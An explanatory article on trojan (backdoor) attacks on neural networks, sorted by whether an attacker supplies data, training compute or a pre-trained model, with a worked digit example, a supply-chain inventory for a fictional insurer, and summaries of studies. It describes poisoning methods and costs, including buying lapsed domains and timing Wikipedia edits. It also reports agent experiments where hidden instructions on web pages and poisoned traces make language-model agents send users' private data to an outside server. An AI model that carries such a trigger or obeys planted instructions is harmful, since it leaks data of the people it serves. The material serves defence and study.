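# Trojan attacks on deep learning, classified by where third parties intervene: data, training compute or pre-trained models

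## What a trojan is, and the three ways a third party can plant one

A trojan is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that stays inactive until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other input, the network works as its owner expects. A trojaned face-recognition system at a door might admit staff and turn strangers away for years, but admit any stranger wearing a certain pair of glasses. The word comes from computer security, where a trojan is a harmful function hidden inside useful software or circuitry. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea from there to neural networks. Many papers call a trojan a "backdoor".

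Liu, Mondal and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, cite a 2017 finding that a few malicious samples sharing a trigger pattern, mixed into the training data, could embed hidden functionality in the trained network. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, identify BadNets, demonstrated by Gu and colleagues, as the first such attack on deep learning. The definition has changed little since. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), which presents a new attack, still describes a backdoor as functionality hidden in an existing model, and says that a network trained on poisoned data learns a "secondary, parasitic task" alongside its intended one.

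Training large networks takes a great deal of data and computing power, so developers download datasets, rent other people's computers, or start from a network that someone else has already trained. Each of these practices gives a third party some control over training, which an attacker can use to plant a trojan.

### How a network comes to hold a second rule

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple processing units called neurons. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes an input layer that takes in the data, hidden layers that do the computing and an output layer that returns the prediction. In an image classifier, the early layers respond to edges and the deeper ones to larger features of the object. The network's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine how strongly each neuron responds to the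 neurons before it.

Nobody writes a rule for recognising a handwritten 7 into those numbers. Training finds them. A computer runs labelled examples through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs lie from the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. *TED-LaST* (2025), a paper on defending against trojans, writes the goal as

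$$f^* = \arg\min_f \sum_i L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

where each $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and $L$ the loss. The trained network $f^*$ is the one with the smallest total loss over the whole training set (in practice, the best that the procedure reaches).

The training loss has no term for what the developer intended, so an example with a false label counts as much as one with a true label. If an attacker adds images that all carry the same small mark and the same false label, the easiest way for the network to fit them is usually to associate the mark with the label. The mark appears in every poisoned image and in no others, so it predicts their label perfectly. Fitting each image as a separate exception would be harder, and getting them all wrong would increase the loss. The thousands of correctly labeled examples keep the ordinary rule in place, so the network learns both that rule and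 the attacker's association.

A network can learn a trojan only if it has capacity left over after learning its proper job, and modern networks generally do. Li and colleagues attribute the attack to the "excessive learning ability" of deep networks, which lets them build a latent connection between a trigger and a label. According to Wang and colleagues, this connection needs only a handful of neurons among millions, which is one reason trojans are hard to find by inspecting a network's internals.

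### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a network that reads handwritten digits and obtains 60,000 labelled images from an outside supplier, as many as in the training set of MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The supplier has taken 600 images of digits other than 0, stamped a small square in the bottom right corner of each, and changed their labels to "0". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned, is 600 / 60,000, or 1%.

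The developer trains the network and then tests it on 10,000 images from a trustworthy source, 1,000 of each digit, none with a square. The network labels 9,900 of them correctly, so its benign accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, is 99%. A network trained on clean data might have scored 99.1%. That gap of ten images is too small to suggest a problem, since the random choice of 10,000 test images alone moves a score at this level by about a tenth of a percentage point.

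The supplier, who knows about the square, runs a different test. He stamps the square on each of the 9,000 test images that do not show a 0, and the network outputs "0" for 8,820 of them. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, is 8,820 / 9,000, or 98%. He leaves out the real zeros because a clean network would label a stamped 0 as "0" anyway. If he counted all 10,000 images, even a clean network would have an attack success rate of about 10%.

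Benign accuracy and attack success rate can both be high because the first covers only images without the square and the second only images with it. Even if one stamped image got into the developer's test set, a wrong answer on it would lower the accuracy by one hundredth of a percentage point. A larger clean test set would measure the network's behavior on ordinary images more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal the trojan because it would still contain no squares.

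A developer can measure a model's benign accuracy at any time, but measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, which normally only the attacker knows. Published success rates come from trojans that researchers planted themselves.

Li and colleagues put the attacker's aims into a single expression, which poisoning attacks make as small as possible:

$$R_s(\text{clean samples}) + \lambda_1 R_b(\text{poisoned samples}) + \lambda_2 R_p(\text{poisoned samples})$$

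The standard risk $R_s$ is the rate of error on ordinary samples; on the test images above it is 1%, the complement of benign accuracy. The backdoor risk $R_b$ is the rate at which triggered samples fail to receive the attacker's label, here 2%. The perceivable risk $R_p$ is the rate at which a person or a program can recognise poisoned samples as malicious. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ express how much the second and third aims matter against the first. (Training needs smooth quantities, so in practice a loss function stands in for these counts of errors.)

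For an attack like the one in the example, which doesn't try to hide the square, $\lambda_2$ is zero and $\lambda_1$ is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, or 600 / 59,400 = 1/99. This is the weight that the poisoned samples get when every example counts equally. A data supplier can raise $\lambda_1$ only by poisoning more samples, which makes discovery more likely. Whoever runs the training can choose another weight or a different loss, and this accounts for much of the difference between the two kinds of attacker.

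Even the crude version can escape notice, since someone who opens 100 of the 60,000 training images at random has about a 37% chance of seeing no square. The square is the textbook trigger, but Li and colleagues list attacks that use faint noise over the whole image, a pair of glasses in front of a camera, an emotionally neutral sentence inserted into a text, or a feature that belongs to the scene, such as racing stripes on a car. Attackers' goals also vary. In object detection, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), an attacker may want the system to miss an object entirely.

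### Two things that are easily confused with trojans

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained network misclassifies it. The attacker does not need to take part in training, but must search for an alteration that works, usually by querying the finished model many times, and exploits differences between how the model and a human respond to the same input. A trojan attacker interferes before the model is used, and so already knows the trigger. Ordinary data poisoning also interferes with training, but it aims to make the model worse in general, so, as Li and colleagues observe, users can easily detect it by measuring performance on a local validation set. That check has little value against a trojan. Targeted poisoning spares general accuracy and makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs, but it uses no trigger, so it gives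 the attacker no way to make the model fail on new inputs.

### The three scenarios

*Backdoor Learning*, by Li and colleagues, distinguishes three situations in which a user loses control of training, according to whether someone else supplied the dataset, the computers that ran the training, or the finished model. Wang and colleagues restated this division in 2022 and attributed it to a survey by Liu, Mondal and colleagues, which appeared a few months before the first version of *Backdoor Learning*. The abstract of Liu and colleagues' survey starts from one of the three cases, outsourcing training to a commercial provider. *Backdoor Learning* gives the detailed account of what the attacker and defender can each control.

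With third-party data, the attacker gives the user a poisoned dataset directly or puts it on the internet, and the user trains a model on it. Wang and colleagues include hired services that collect or label data in this case, so a developer who gathered every image in-house can still fall into it if an outside firm wrote the labels. The attacker can change only the training examples. The user runs the training, owns the resulting model and can clean the dataset, so this is the most favourable of the three cases for a defender.

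With third-party compute, the user sends a clean dataset, a model structure and a training schedule (the order of the data, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps) to an outside platform, which returns a trained model. A malicious platform can poison the data after it arrives or alter the schedule during training. Li and colleagues assume that it cannot alter the model's structure, because the user would notice. The user cannot control the data and schedule that the platform actually uses, but can modify the returned model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a small local set of clean examples.

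Users have the least information when they adopt a pre-trained model, because the attacker has chosen the data, the training schedule and the model's structure. The attacker offers the model for download or through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes the user's inputs and returns outputs. The attacker need not build the model from scratch. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), a paper on defences that uses the same three scenarios, describes attackers who plant a trojan in a popular model and upload the altered copy to a public repository.

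This last case is more common than Wang and colleagues suggest when they associate it with users who are not experts in deep learning. In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of practitioners, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% used no third-party models at all. The practice had received less attention in research, where 12 of the 32 backdoor papers compared with the survey answers studied a victim who fine-tunes a third-party model.

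### Who controls what

Li and colleagues summarise the scenarios in a table of four items that the attacker or defender may control: the training set, the training schedule, the model and the inference pipeline. The inference pipeline is everything around the model in use, including any processing of an input before it reaches the model. The version below shows who controls each item. It splits the pre-trained model case in two because Li and colleagues count the defender's control of the model in that case as only partial.

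| What the user took from a third party | Training set | Training schedule | Model | Inference pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Attacker and defender | Defender | Defender | Defender |
| Computing power for training | Attacker | Attacker | Defender | Defender |
| A pre-trained model, with its weights | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker and defender | Defender |
| A pre-trained model, through an API only | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Defender |

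"Attacker and defender" means the attacker acts first and the defender can act afterwards. For example, a user can filter a dataset that a supplier poisoned, or retrain a model that a publisher trained.

The last two rows differ in whether the user has the weights, which make up most of a network's parameters. A user who has downloaded them can examine the network, remove neurons, or fine-tune it. An API customer can only transform an input before sending it, or decline to send it. Many proposed defences are therefore unavailable to API customers. *Expose Before You Defend*, for instance, assumes a defender with full access to the model and clean data amounting to about 1%, even though its threat model includes all three scenarios.

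"Model" means different things in the entries for the attacker and the defender. For the attacker, Li and colleagues mean control of the network's structure, so they record a platform that runs the training as having no control of the model, even though it determines the weights it sends back. For the defender, they mean the ability to change the trained network. The row for computing power makes sense only if "Model" has these two meanings, and it also assumes that users notice a changed structure. That assumption looks safe for a small network of standard design, but less safe when software has designed the network automatically. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that automated design pipelines can hide malicious logic inside increasingly complex structures, where it is harder to detect.

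Other surveys classify trojan attacks differently, and some cover routes that the three scenarios leave out. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also includes flaws in the software frameworks developers use to build models; collaborative learning, in which many participants contribute to training, as when Google trains word prediction on data held on users' phones; and hardware faults induced to alter a model's weights. In one experiment that Li and colleagues report, flipping 84 of 88 million bits was enough to plant a trojan in an image classifier. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* sorts trojans by whether the attacker altered the data, the weights or the architecture. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* uses five axes, of which the stage of injection is one; others include the type of trigger and the labelling of the poisoned samples.

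The attack in *Everyone's a little bit racist* does not fit the table. The attacker has no control over training and uses a wrapper that transforms inputs to exploit biases already present in a deployed model. This happens at the point of use, but Li and colleagues give the defender control of the inference pipeline in every scenario. For a user who wants to know whom they had to trust, the three scenarios are still more convenient than a division by trigger type or by which part of the network was altered. The user does not know those details but can usually establish what came from outside.

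### The claim that attacks and defences carry over

The attacker has more control, and the defender less, in each successive row of the table. Li and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for one scenario can also occur in later ones, and that defences designed for one scenario can also be used in earlier ones.

A training platform or the publisher of a finished model can do anything to a training set that a data supplier can. Li and colleagues therefore say that BadNets, which needs only poisoned samples, could happen in all three scenarios. But someone who can only supply data cannot carry out an attack that depends on a special loss function.

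The reasoning is reversed for defences. A developer who has trained a network on suspect data can inspect or repair it with any method available to someone who downloads a finished model. The downloader, however, can't filter the training set without having it. API customers again have the fewest options. They can, for example, shrink or flip an image before submitting it, but so can everyone else.

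All of this describes what attackers and users can do. A user needs access to a model's weights to fine-tune it, but having that access does not show that fine-tuning will remove the trojan. Saying that a defence carries over to another kind of attack therefore means only that the user can still apply it. Only experiments can show how well it works against each kind of attacker.

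## Working out which scenario a model falls under

Most models have more than one outside supplier, so a developer can rarely place a model by asking a single question about it. It is safer to list the ingredients and ask about each. For a language model, the list should cover:

- the raw data and the labels
- preference data, meaning pairs of answers with a note of which is better
- synthetic data, meaning examples that another model wrote
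- the training code and the computers that ran it
- the base weights, if training started from an existing model
- adapters, which are small files of extra weights that adjust a base model's behaviour

For each ingredient, the developer records who supplied it, what that supplier could have changed, and what evidence remains. An ingredient often has several suppliers. A data vendor may have bought part of its collection elsewhere and hired another firm to label the data, but the invoice will show only the vendor.

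The scenario depends on whether the supplier could have changed the training examples, the training run or the finished weights. A model can fall under several scenarios at once.

Developers should collect the evidence at delivery, because much of it disappears later. For example, they can easily record a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file does. Anyone can later use the hash to check that a dataset hasn't changed since delivery, though it can't show that the dataset was clean when it arrived.

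The questionnaire behind *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* is a useful start for such a list. It covers what code developers use, where they train, whether they use third-party models, what share of their training data comes from public sources, and whether outsiders can access the data or the model's parameters. Developers would need to add questions about who wrote the labels and about preference data, synthetic data and adapters.

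### One company, three scenarios

Suppose an insurer, Harrow, wants an assistant that drafts replies to claims. It downloads a language model from a public repository, along with an adapter that improves the model's German. It buys 40,000 claim letters with sample replies from a data vendor, pays a second firm to rank pairs of draft replies, and uses a commercial model's API to generate another 10,000 letters. Harrow's engineers then fine-tune the downloaded model on rented cloud machines, using an open-source training library.

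| Ingredient | Who supplied it | What they could change | Evidence that remains | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The vendor and its sources | The text of any letter | The files and their hash; a list of sources, if the contract requires one | Data |
| Labels (the sample replies) | Annotators working for the vendor | The reply to any letter | The replies; a record of who wrote each, if the vendor kept one | Data |
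| Preference data | The ranking firm | Which reply ranks higher | The pairs, which Harrow's staff can rank again | Data |
| Synthetic data | The commercial model's operator | The content of the generated letters | Prompts, outputs and the model's version | Data |
| Code | The library's maintainers and the authors of the packages it uses | How training runs, including the loss | Version numbers and source code | None of the three |
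| Compute | The cloud provider | The data and schedule during the run, and the resulting weights | Logs and intermediate copies of the model, if Harrow saved them | Compute |
| Base weights | The publisher | Anything about the base model | The file and its hash; the publisher's account of the training | Pre-trained model |
| Adapter | An anonymous uploader | How the model behaves with the adapter attached | The file and its hash | Pre-trained model |

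Harrow faces all three scenarios at once, so it must plan for an attacker as powerful as a model's publisher. However, the checks it can run differ by scenario. It can read, filter or discard the letters it bought, but not the text used to train the base model, because it never had that text. If Harrow classified the whole project as "pre-trained model", it would overlook checks it can still run on a large part of its data.

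The compute row depends on what kind of service Harrow is renting. In the scenario that Li and colleagues describe, the platform runs the training, as managed fine-tuning services do. Harrow's engineers instead run their own script on rented machines, so a dishonest provider would have to interfere with a running job or with stored files. That is probably harder than secretly running a different job, but the provider owns the hardware and Harrow might not notice. The inventory should record which kind of service it was and who wrote the logs, since logs written by the provider are only its own account of what happened.

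### How common outside ingredients are

Harrow's position is ordinary, judging by the practitioner survey in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry answered at least part of an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and Slack communities, and about half had models in production. As the previous section reported, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 24.3% denied using any. Respondents could choose several answers, including using such models unchanged or only during development, so these two figures don't split the sample into users and non-users. More respondents, 88.8%, used open-source code.

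In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not access their training data. Yet at least 42% of this group took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 17% took more than half from such sources. Anyone who can edit one of those sources can influence a dataset that its owner regards as closed, so an inventory has to look beyond the developer's own access controls.

The survey also raises doubts about how realistic much of the research is. Of the 32 backdoor papers it used for comparison, 20 assumed an attacker who alters 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents drew that share of their data from public sources, and most who gave a figure drew either less or much more.

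These figures are rough and now three years old. The respondents were English speakers, with a bias towards Europe, and the researchers put the margin of error at about 6%. Each respondent chose one project to describe, so the percentages don't represent all the models in use. The researchers also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so companies that rely entirely on someone else's API are probably underrepresented.

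### When the publisher is innocent

The party named in the "base weights" row may have done nothing wrong. Suppose an attacker puts poisoned text on public web pages. A publisher honestly trains a model on those pages and releases it, and Harrow downloads it. Harrow then has only the defences available to someone who downloads a finished model, even though the attacker could only supply data.

The publisher's good faith is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. A digital signature would prove that the weights came from the publisher, but not that they are free of trojans. The inventory should trace the base model back to its own data sources where the publisher discloses them, and list them as "unknown" where it doesn't. Harrow also can't tell from the download whether the attacker was the publisher or someone upstream, so it has to plan for the stronger of the two.

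For this chain to work, the trojan must survive the next user's fine-tuning. Users who adapt an image classifier usually replace its final layers, because the new task has different labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes an early attack in which the trigger still caused errors after this change but could no longer make the model output a label the attacker had chosen, because the attacker didn't know the new labels. Fine-tuning a language model offers less protection, because the model normally keeps its vocabulary and can still produce the text the attacker intended.

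### Trojans in AI agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether trojans survive, along with two other ways of planting them. They studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser. Developers train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Many developers collect traces by running a strong "teacher" model on tasks, then fine-tune a smaller "student" model on them.

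The planted behaviour was mostly to send the user's private information to an outside server when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured it on two standard sets of tasks, τ-Bench for customer service and WebArena for web browsing. The main experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Where the attacker got in | Attack success, customer service | Attack success, web browsing |
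|---|---|---|
| Training traces | 97.1%, with 100 poisoned traces (2.5%) | 99.1%, with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
| Base model, which the victim then fine-tuned on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| The environment where the teacher collected traces | 100%, with 200 poisoned samples (5%) | 91.7%, with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

In the first experiment, the attacker posed as a data provider. In customer service, the attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned traces, but it succeeded 1% of the time with 80 and 97% of the time with 100. This threshold depends on the trigger and the model, so 80 traces may not be safe in other cases. In web browsing, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a natural-language trigger worked 98.2% of the time and a random-looking string of the same length only 8.4%. Larger models were no safer. At the same poisoning rate in customer service, the attack succeeded 47% of the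 time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The second experiment comes closest to the case of an innocent publisher. Boisvert and colleagues took models that they had trojaned through data alone and fine-tuned them on clean examples, as an unsuspecting developer would. The agents got better at their tasks at first and kept the trojan. But half of the starting model's training data for customer service was poisoned, and a quarter for web browsing, which is more than someone could expect to achieve by planting a few pages on the internet. The result shows that a trojan can survive clean fine-tuning when much of the original training data was poisoned, but leaves open whether it would survive if only a little was.

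The environment is the least familiar route of attack. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher will use and hides an instruction to leak data in it, without ever touching the dataset. If the teacher obeys, its mistake becomes a training example for the student. In the web experiment, other models labelled the traces and discarded the poor ones before training, but 1,242 poisoned samples still passed the filter.

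Hidden instructions of this kind can also fool an agent that nobody has tampered with, so the researchers measured how much the training added. Before fine-tuning, the same instruction succeeded 17% of the time in customer service and 41% in web browsing. Training on the teacher's record raised these figures to 100% and 91.7%, so it accounted for most of the attack's success in customer service and a smaller share in web browsing. The attack also needs a teacher that follows the instruction. The web experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, and a more resistant teacher would produce fewer poisoned traces or none.

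A developer who measured only task performance would have seen good results from these agents. In customer service, the student trained in the compromised environment completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before fine-tuning. Screening the data helped little in most cases. Of four off-the-shelf safety models, the best flagged 69.3% of the poisoned web samples from the compromised environment, but none flagged more than 21% in any other test.

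A compromised environment belongs under the third-party data scenario, because the attacker can influence only the training examples. A developer could easily miss this case, since nobody sold or donated a dataset. If Harrow let a model browse other insurers' websites to gather examples, every site it visited would belong in the "who supplied it" column.

### Other ways of dividing the attacks

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) classifies attacks only by whether the attacker ran the training. The attacker has full control if they ran it, and partial control if someone else ran it and they could only interfere with the data. This scheme deals well with an honest publisher who unknowingly releases a poisoned model, because it separates the person who trains the model from the person who uses it. The three scenarios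 tend to merge these two defenders. Under partial control, the trainer can inspect the training set, while the user can check only the finished model and its inputs. The honest publisher's model is therefore a case of partial control, even though the user's options are the same as under full control.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish attackers who can write false labels from those who can't. Both fall under third-party data, but labels have their own row in the inventory because the difference matters in practice. If Harrow's own staff wrote the replies to the purchased letters, a dishonest vendor would have to poison the letters in a way that still produced the reply the attacker wanted.

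This division is so simple that it counts both a training platform and a model's publisher as having full control. The difference between them would matter to Harrow, which chooses the model's structure and supplies the data when it uses a training platform but does neither when it uses a published model.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* instead divides attacks into six groups. Three of them, data collection, outsourcing and pretrained models, correspond roughly to the three scenarios. The other three are code poisoning, collaborative learning and attacks after deployment.

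Code poisoning explains the odd entry in Harrow's table. In the attack that the 2020 survey describes, someone alters the part of a software library that computes the loss. The altered code creates triggered examples during training, so the dataset on disk stays clean and inspecting it doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker never sees the data, the model or the results, and can reach everyone who installs the library. The relevant code can run to tens of thousands of lines, so reading it is a poor safeguard. In effect, the library's author can do what a dishonest training platform could, even when a company trains on its own computers. If there are only three scenarios, code poisoning fits best under third-party compute.

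Collaborative learning fits these scenarios less well. In its most common form, a server sends a shared model to many participants, each trains it on private data, and the server combines the updated copies. Each participant fully controls a small share of the training, so it has more control than a data supplier but less than a training platform. The server can't inspect the data because the arrangement is meant to keep it private. In one experiment the survey describes, one dishonest participant gave the shared model an attack success rate of 100% in a single round, although the rate fell as training continued.

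Attacks after deployment change the weights of a model already in use, so an inspection before release can't detect them. The change could come, for example, from another customer's program on the same physical machine in a cloud. In 2020 there was little evidence that such attacks were practical. The bit-flipping experiment mentioned in the previous section identified which bits to change but did not include the hardware attack that would change them. Still, if Harrow runs its finished assistant in the rented cloud, the inventory needs one more row for the machines that hold the weights after training.

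## Third-party data: what a data supplier can do

The vendor that sells Harrow its 40,000 claim letters can put anything it likes into them, but it can't change anything after delivery. It never sees the training run, and Harrow may mix in other data the vendor doesn't know about. A data-only attacker is someone who, like this vendor, can change only the training examples.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) uses "data poisoning" for attacks that alter only the training data and "model poisoning" for attacks that also alter the training procedure. Other papers call both "poisoning", so a reader has to check what access the attacker had in an experiment before applying its results to a purchased dataset.

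The attacker also has to get the trigger into the finished model's input. This is easy with Harrow's assistant, because anyone who files a claim chooses the words the assistant reads. A model that receives only a company's internal records is harder to reach, unless the trigger appears in those records anyway.

### What the supplier controls and what it has to guess

The opening section gave the attacker's aims as a sum of three risks but left out who adjusts what. In full, Li and colleagues write the objective as a minimisation over two things, the trigger $t$ and the network's weights $w$:

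$$\min_{t,\,w}\; R_s(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{P}) + \lambda_1 R_b(\mathcal{P}) + \lambda_2 R_p(\mathcal{P})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $\mathcal{P}$ the part of it that the attacker poisons. The standard, backdoor and perceivable risks are averages over samples $x$ with true label $y$:

$$R_s = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C(x)\neq y\}\big], \quad R_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{C(x')\neq S(y)\}\big], \quad R_p = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x')\big]$$

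$C(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and $x'$ is the same sample with the trigger added. $S(y)$ is the label the attacker wants in place of $y$. $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $d(x')$ equals 1 when a person or program recognises $x'$ as malicious.

In the digit example, $S(y)$ was 0 for every digit. An attacker can also shift every label by one, so that a stamped 3 is labelled 4 and a stamped 4 is labelled 5. Defences that look for one favoured label can miss this version. If the weight $\lambda_2$ on the perceivable risk is infinite, the attacker rejects any poisoned image that differs visibly from its original, however much this lowers the attack's success rate.

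A data supplier controls only part of this minimisation. It chooses the trigger, the samples to poison and their new labels. The victim then trains the weights $w$ with a loss that the supplier did not choose. The supplier can test its attack on a stand-in model, but the test is only as good as the supplier's guess about the victim's model. Some attackers compute the trigger that most strongly affects a particular network, but Li and colleagues report that such triggers tend to overfit to that network's structure or its state when the trigger was computed. A supplier that provides only part of the training set must also invent substitutes for the data it can't see, and few researchers have studied this harder case.

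Many data-poisoning papers, as Fendley and colleagues point out, assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, rather than having to guess it, and can test the poison against it. A success rate reported under this assumption measures how well the attack works when the attacker has guessed correctly.

### Which inspections a poisoned sample passes

The supplier in the digit example left two kinds of evidence in each poisoned image, a visible square and a wrong label, but an attacker can remove either.

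The attacker can hide the trigger by replacing the square with a faint change spread over the image. A 7 with this trigger looks like any other 7, but its label is still "0", so someone who compares images with their labels can notice the mismatch. However, large datasets contain many accidental labelling mistakes, so one wrong label is weak evidence of an attack. Many images wrongly given the same label would be more suspicious.

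In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. The supplier stamps the square on genuine zeros and keeps the label "0", so a person who checks every label will find nothing wrong. But the network can already recognise a zero by its shape, so it may not learn to rely on the square. Attackers therefore alter the images first to make the natural features less reliable and the trigger more useful. Li and colleagues report that clean-label attacks still usually succeed less often than attacks with false labels. Attackers can also poison fewer images. A balanced set of 60,000 digits has about 6,000 zeros, so the poisoning rate can't exceed about 10%.

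| Trigger | Label | Looking at the inputs alone | Comparing each input with its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | False | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Hidden | False | Fails | Can reveal it |
| Visible | Correct | Can reveal it | Fails |
| Hidden | Correct | Fails | Fails |

The entries describe what a careful person could notice in a poisoned sample they happened to open. Automated checks can find patterns that a person would miss, but they also miss some attacks. Li and colleagues describe data-only attacks that give every poisoned image a different trigger, defeating many defences that assume the images share a pattern.

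This scheme needs some adjustment for text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of ordinary documents. Each word is the label for the words before it, so whoever writes a document also writes its labels. An inspector has no separate answer to compare with the input and can only check whether the document reads normally. Fine-tuning data is easier to check because it usually pairs each input with an answer. Harrow's staff can read a claim letter and judge whether the sample reply fits it.

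Hiding a trigger is harder in text than in an image, since changing one word can introduce a grammar or spelling mistake. Early attacks on language models inserted odd strings such as "cf". Later attacks used a property of the whole passage as the trigger, such as its sentence structure, so there was no single word for a filter to find.

A supplier can also poison a dataset by leaving examples out. Inspecting the delivered samples would not reveal this directly. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all the literature deals with insertion and substitution, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied.

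### Who can reach the data

A vendor or annotator has access to the data by contract. It is harder to judge whether an outsider can poison data that developers collect from the internet, and for years researchers assumed that this was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption on ten popular datasets.

These datasets were lists of web addresses with captions or names attached, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some of the addresses were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them, and anyone who bought such a domain could choose the images that later downloaders received. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of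 their domains had lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting it.

Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset and recorded the requests to them without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Someone who buys a domain controls the images it hosts but not their captions. They can still make a caption false by replacing its image, so they aren't limited to clean-label poisoning. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on the altered dataset misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a second test, replacing the same number of images made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe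 more than 90% of the time. Both attacks are targeted poisoning rather than trojans because they use no trigger. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about trojans, though they are good evidence that outsiders could tamper with the data.

Carlini and colleagues also studied poisoning through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a published schedule, and a malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. From records of past edits, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. They made no edits, and expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

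The study found no signs in the two datasets it checked that anyone had already bought domains for this purpose. Six of the affected datasets now come with hashes of their images, so a downloader can detect a swapped image.

Wikipedia makes up a small part of what a modern language model reads. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They asked whether an attacker could poison those pages by posting comments on them, and followed the comments through each stage of the process:

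- Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% had a comment section that the researchers could detect.
- When they put their own text in place of existing comments, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text from a page.
- Of those pages, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality used to build Dolma 3.

Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. The filters removed most of the pages, but the poison had little to do with this, since pages with their natural comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Advertisements also place outsiders' text on a page, but they did not work for poisoning because their content did not appear in the extracted text.

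Graf and colleagues based the estimate on a simulation and posted nothing on live sites, so it leaves out spam protection that runs on a site's own servers. It also relies on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In a separate test, such rewriting removed strings of nonsense but kept about two thirds of the planted false claims.

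Outsiders have fewer obvious ways to reach fine-tuning data, which developers usually buy or write themselves. A hostile contractor could poison it, and so could an attacker who compromises a website where a model gathers traces, as in the agent experiments of the previous section. Nobody seems to have measured how easily an attacker could get a contract to supply this data.

### How much poison a model needs

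Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same share amounts to more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), 0.1% is 260 million tokens. If a fixed share were necessary, larger models would be safer because few attackers could write enough poisoned text.

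In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting set-ups, 72 in total.

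The trojan was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They added the trigger to 300 test prompts and counted the attack as a success if perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased by more than 50.

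The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. Models of different sizes also learned the trojan after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents, even though they had seen very different amounts of clean text.

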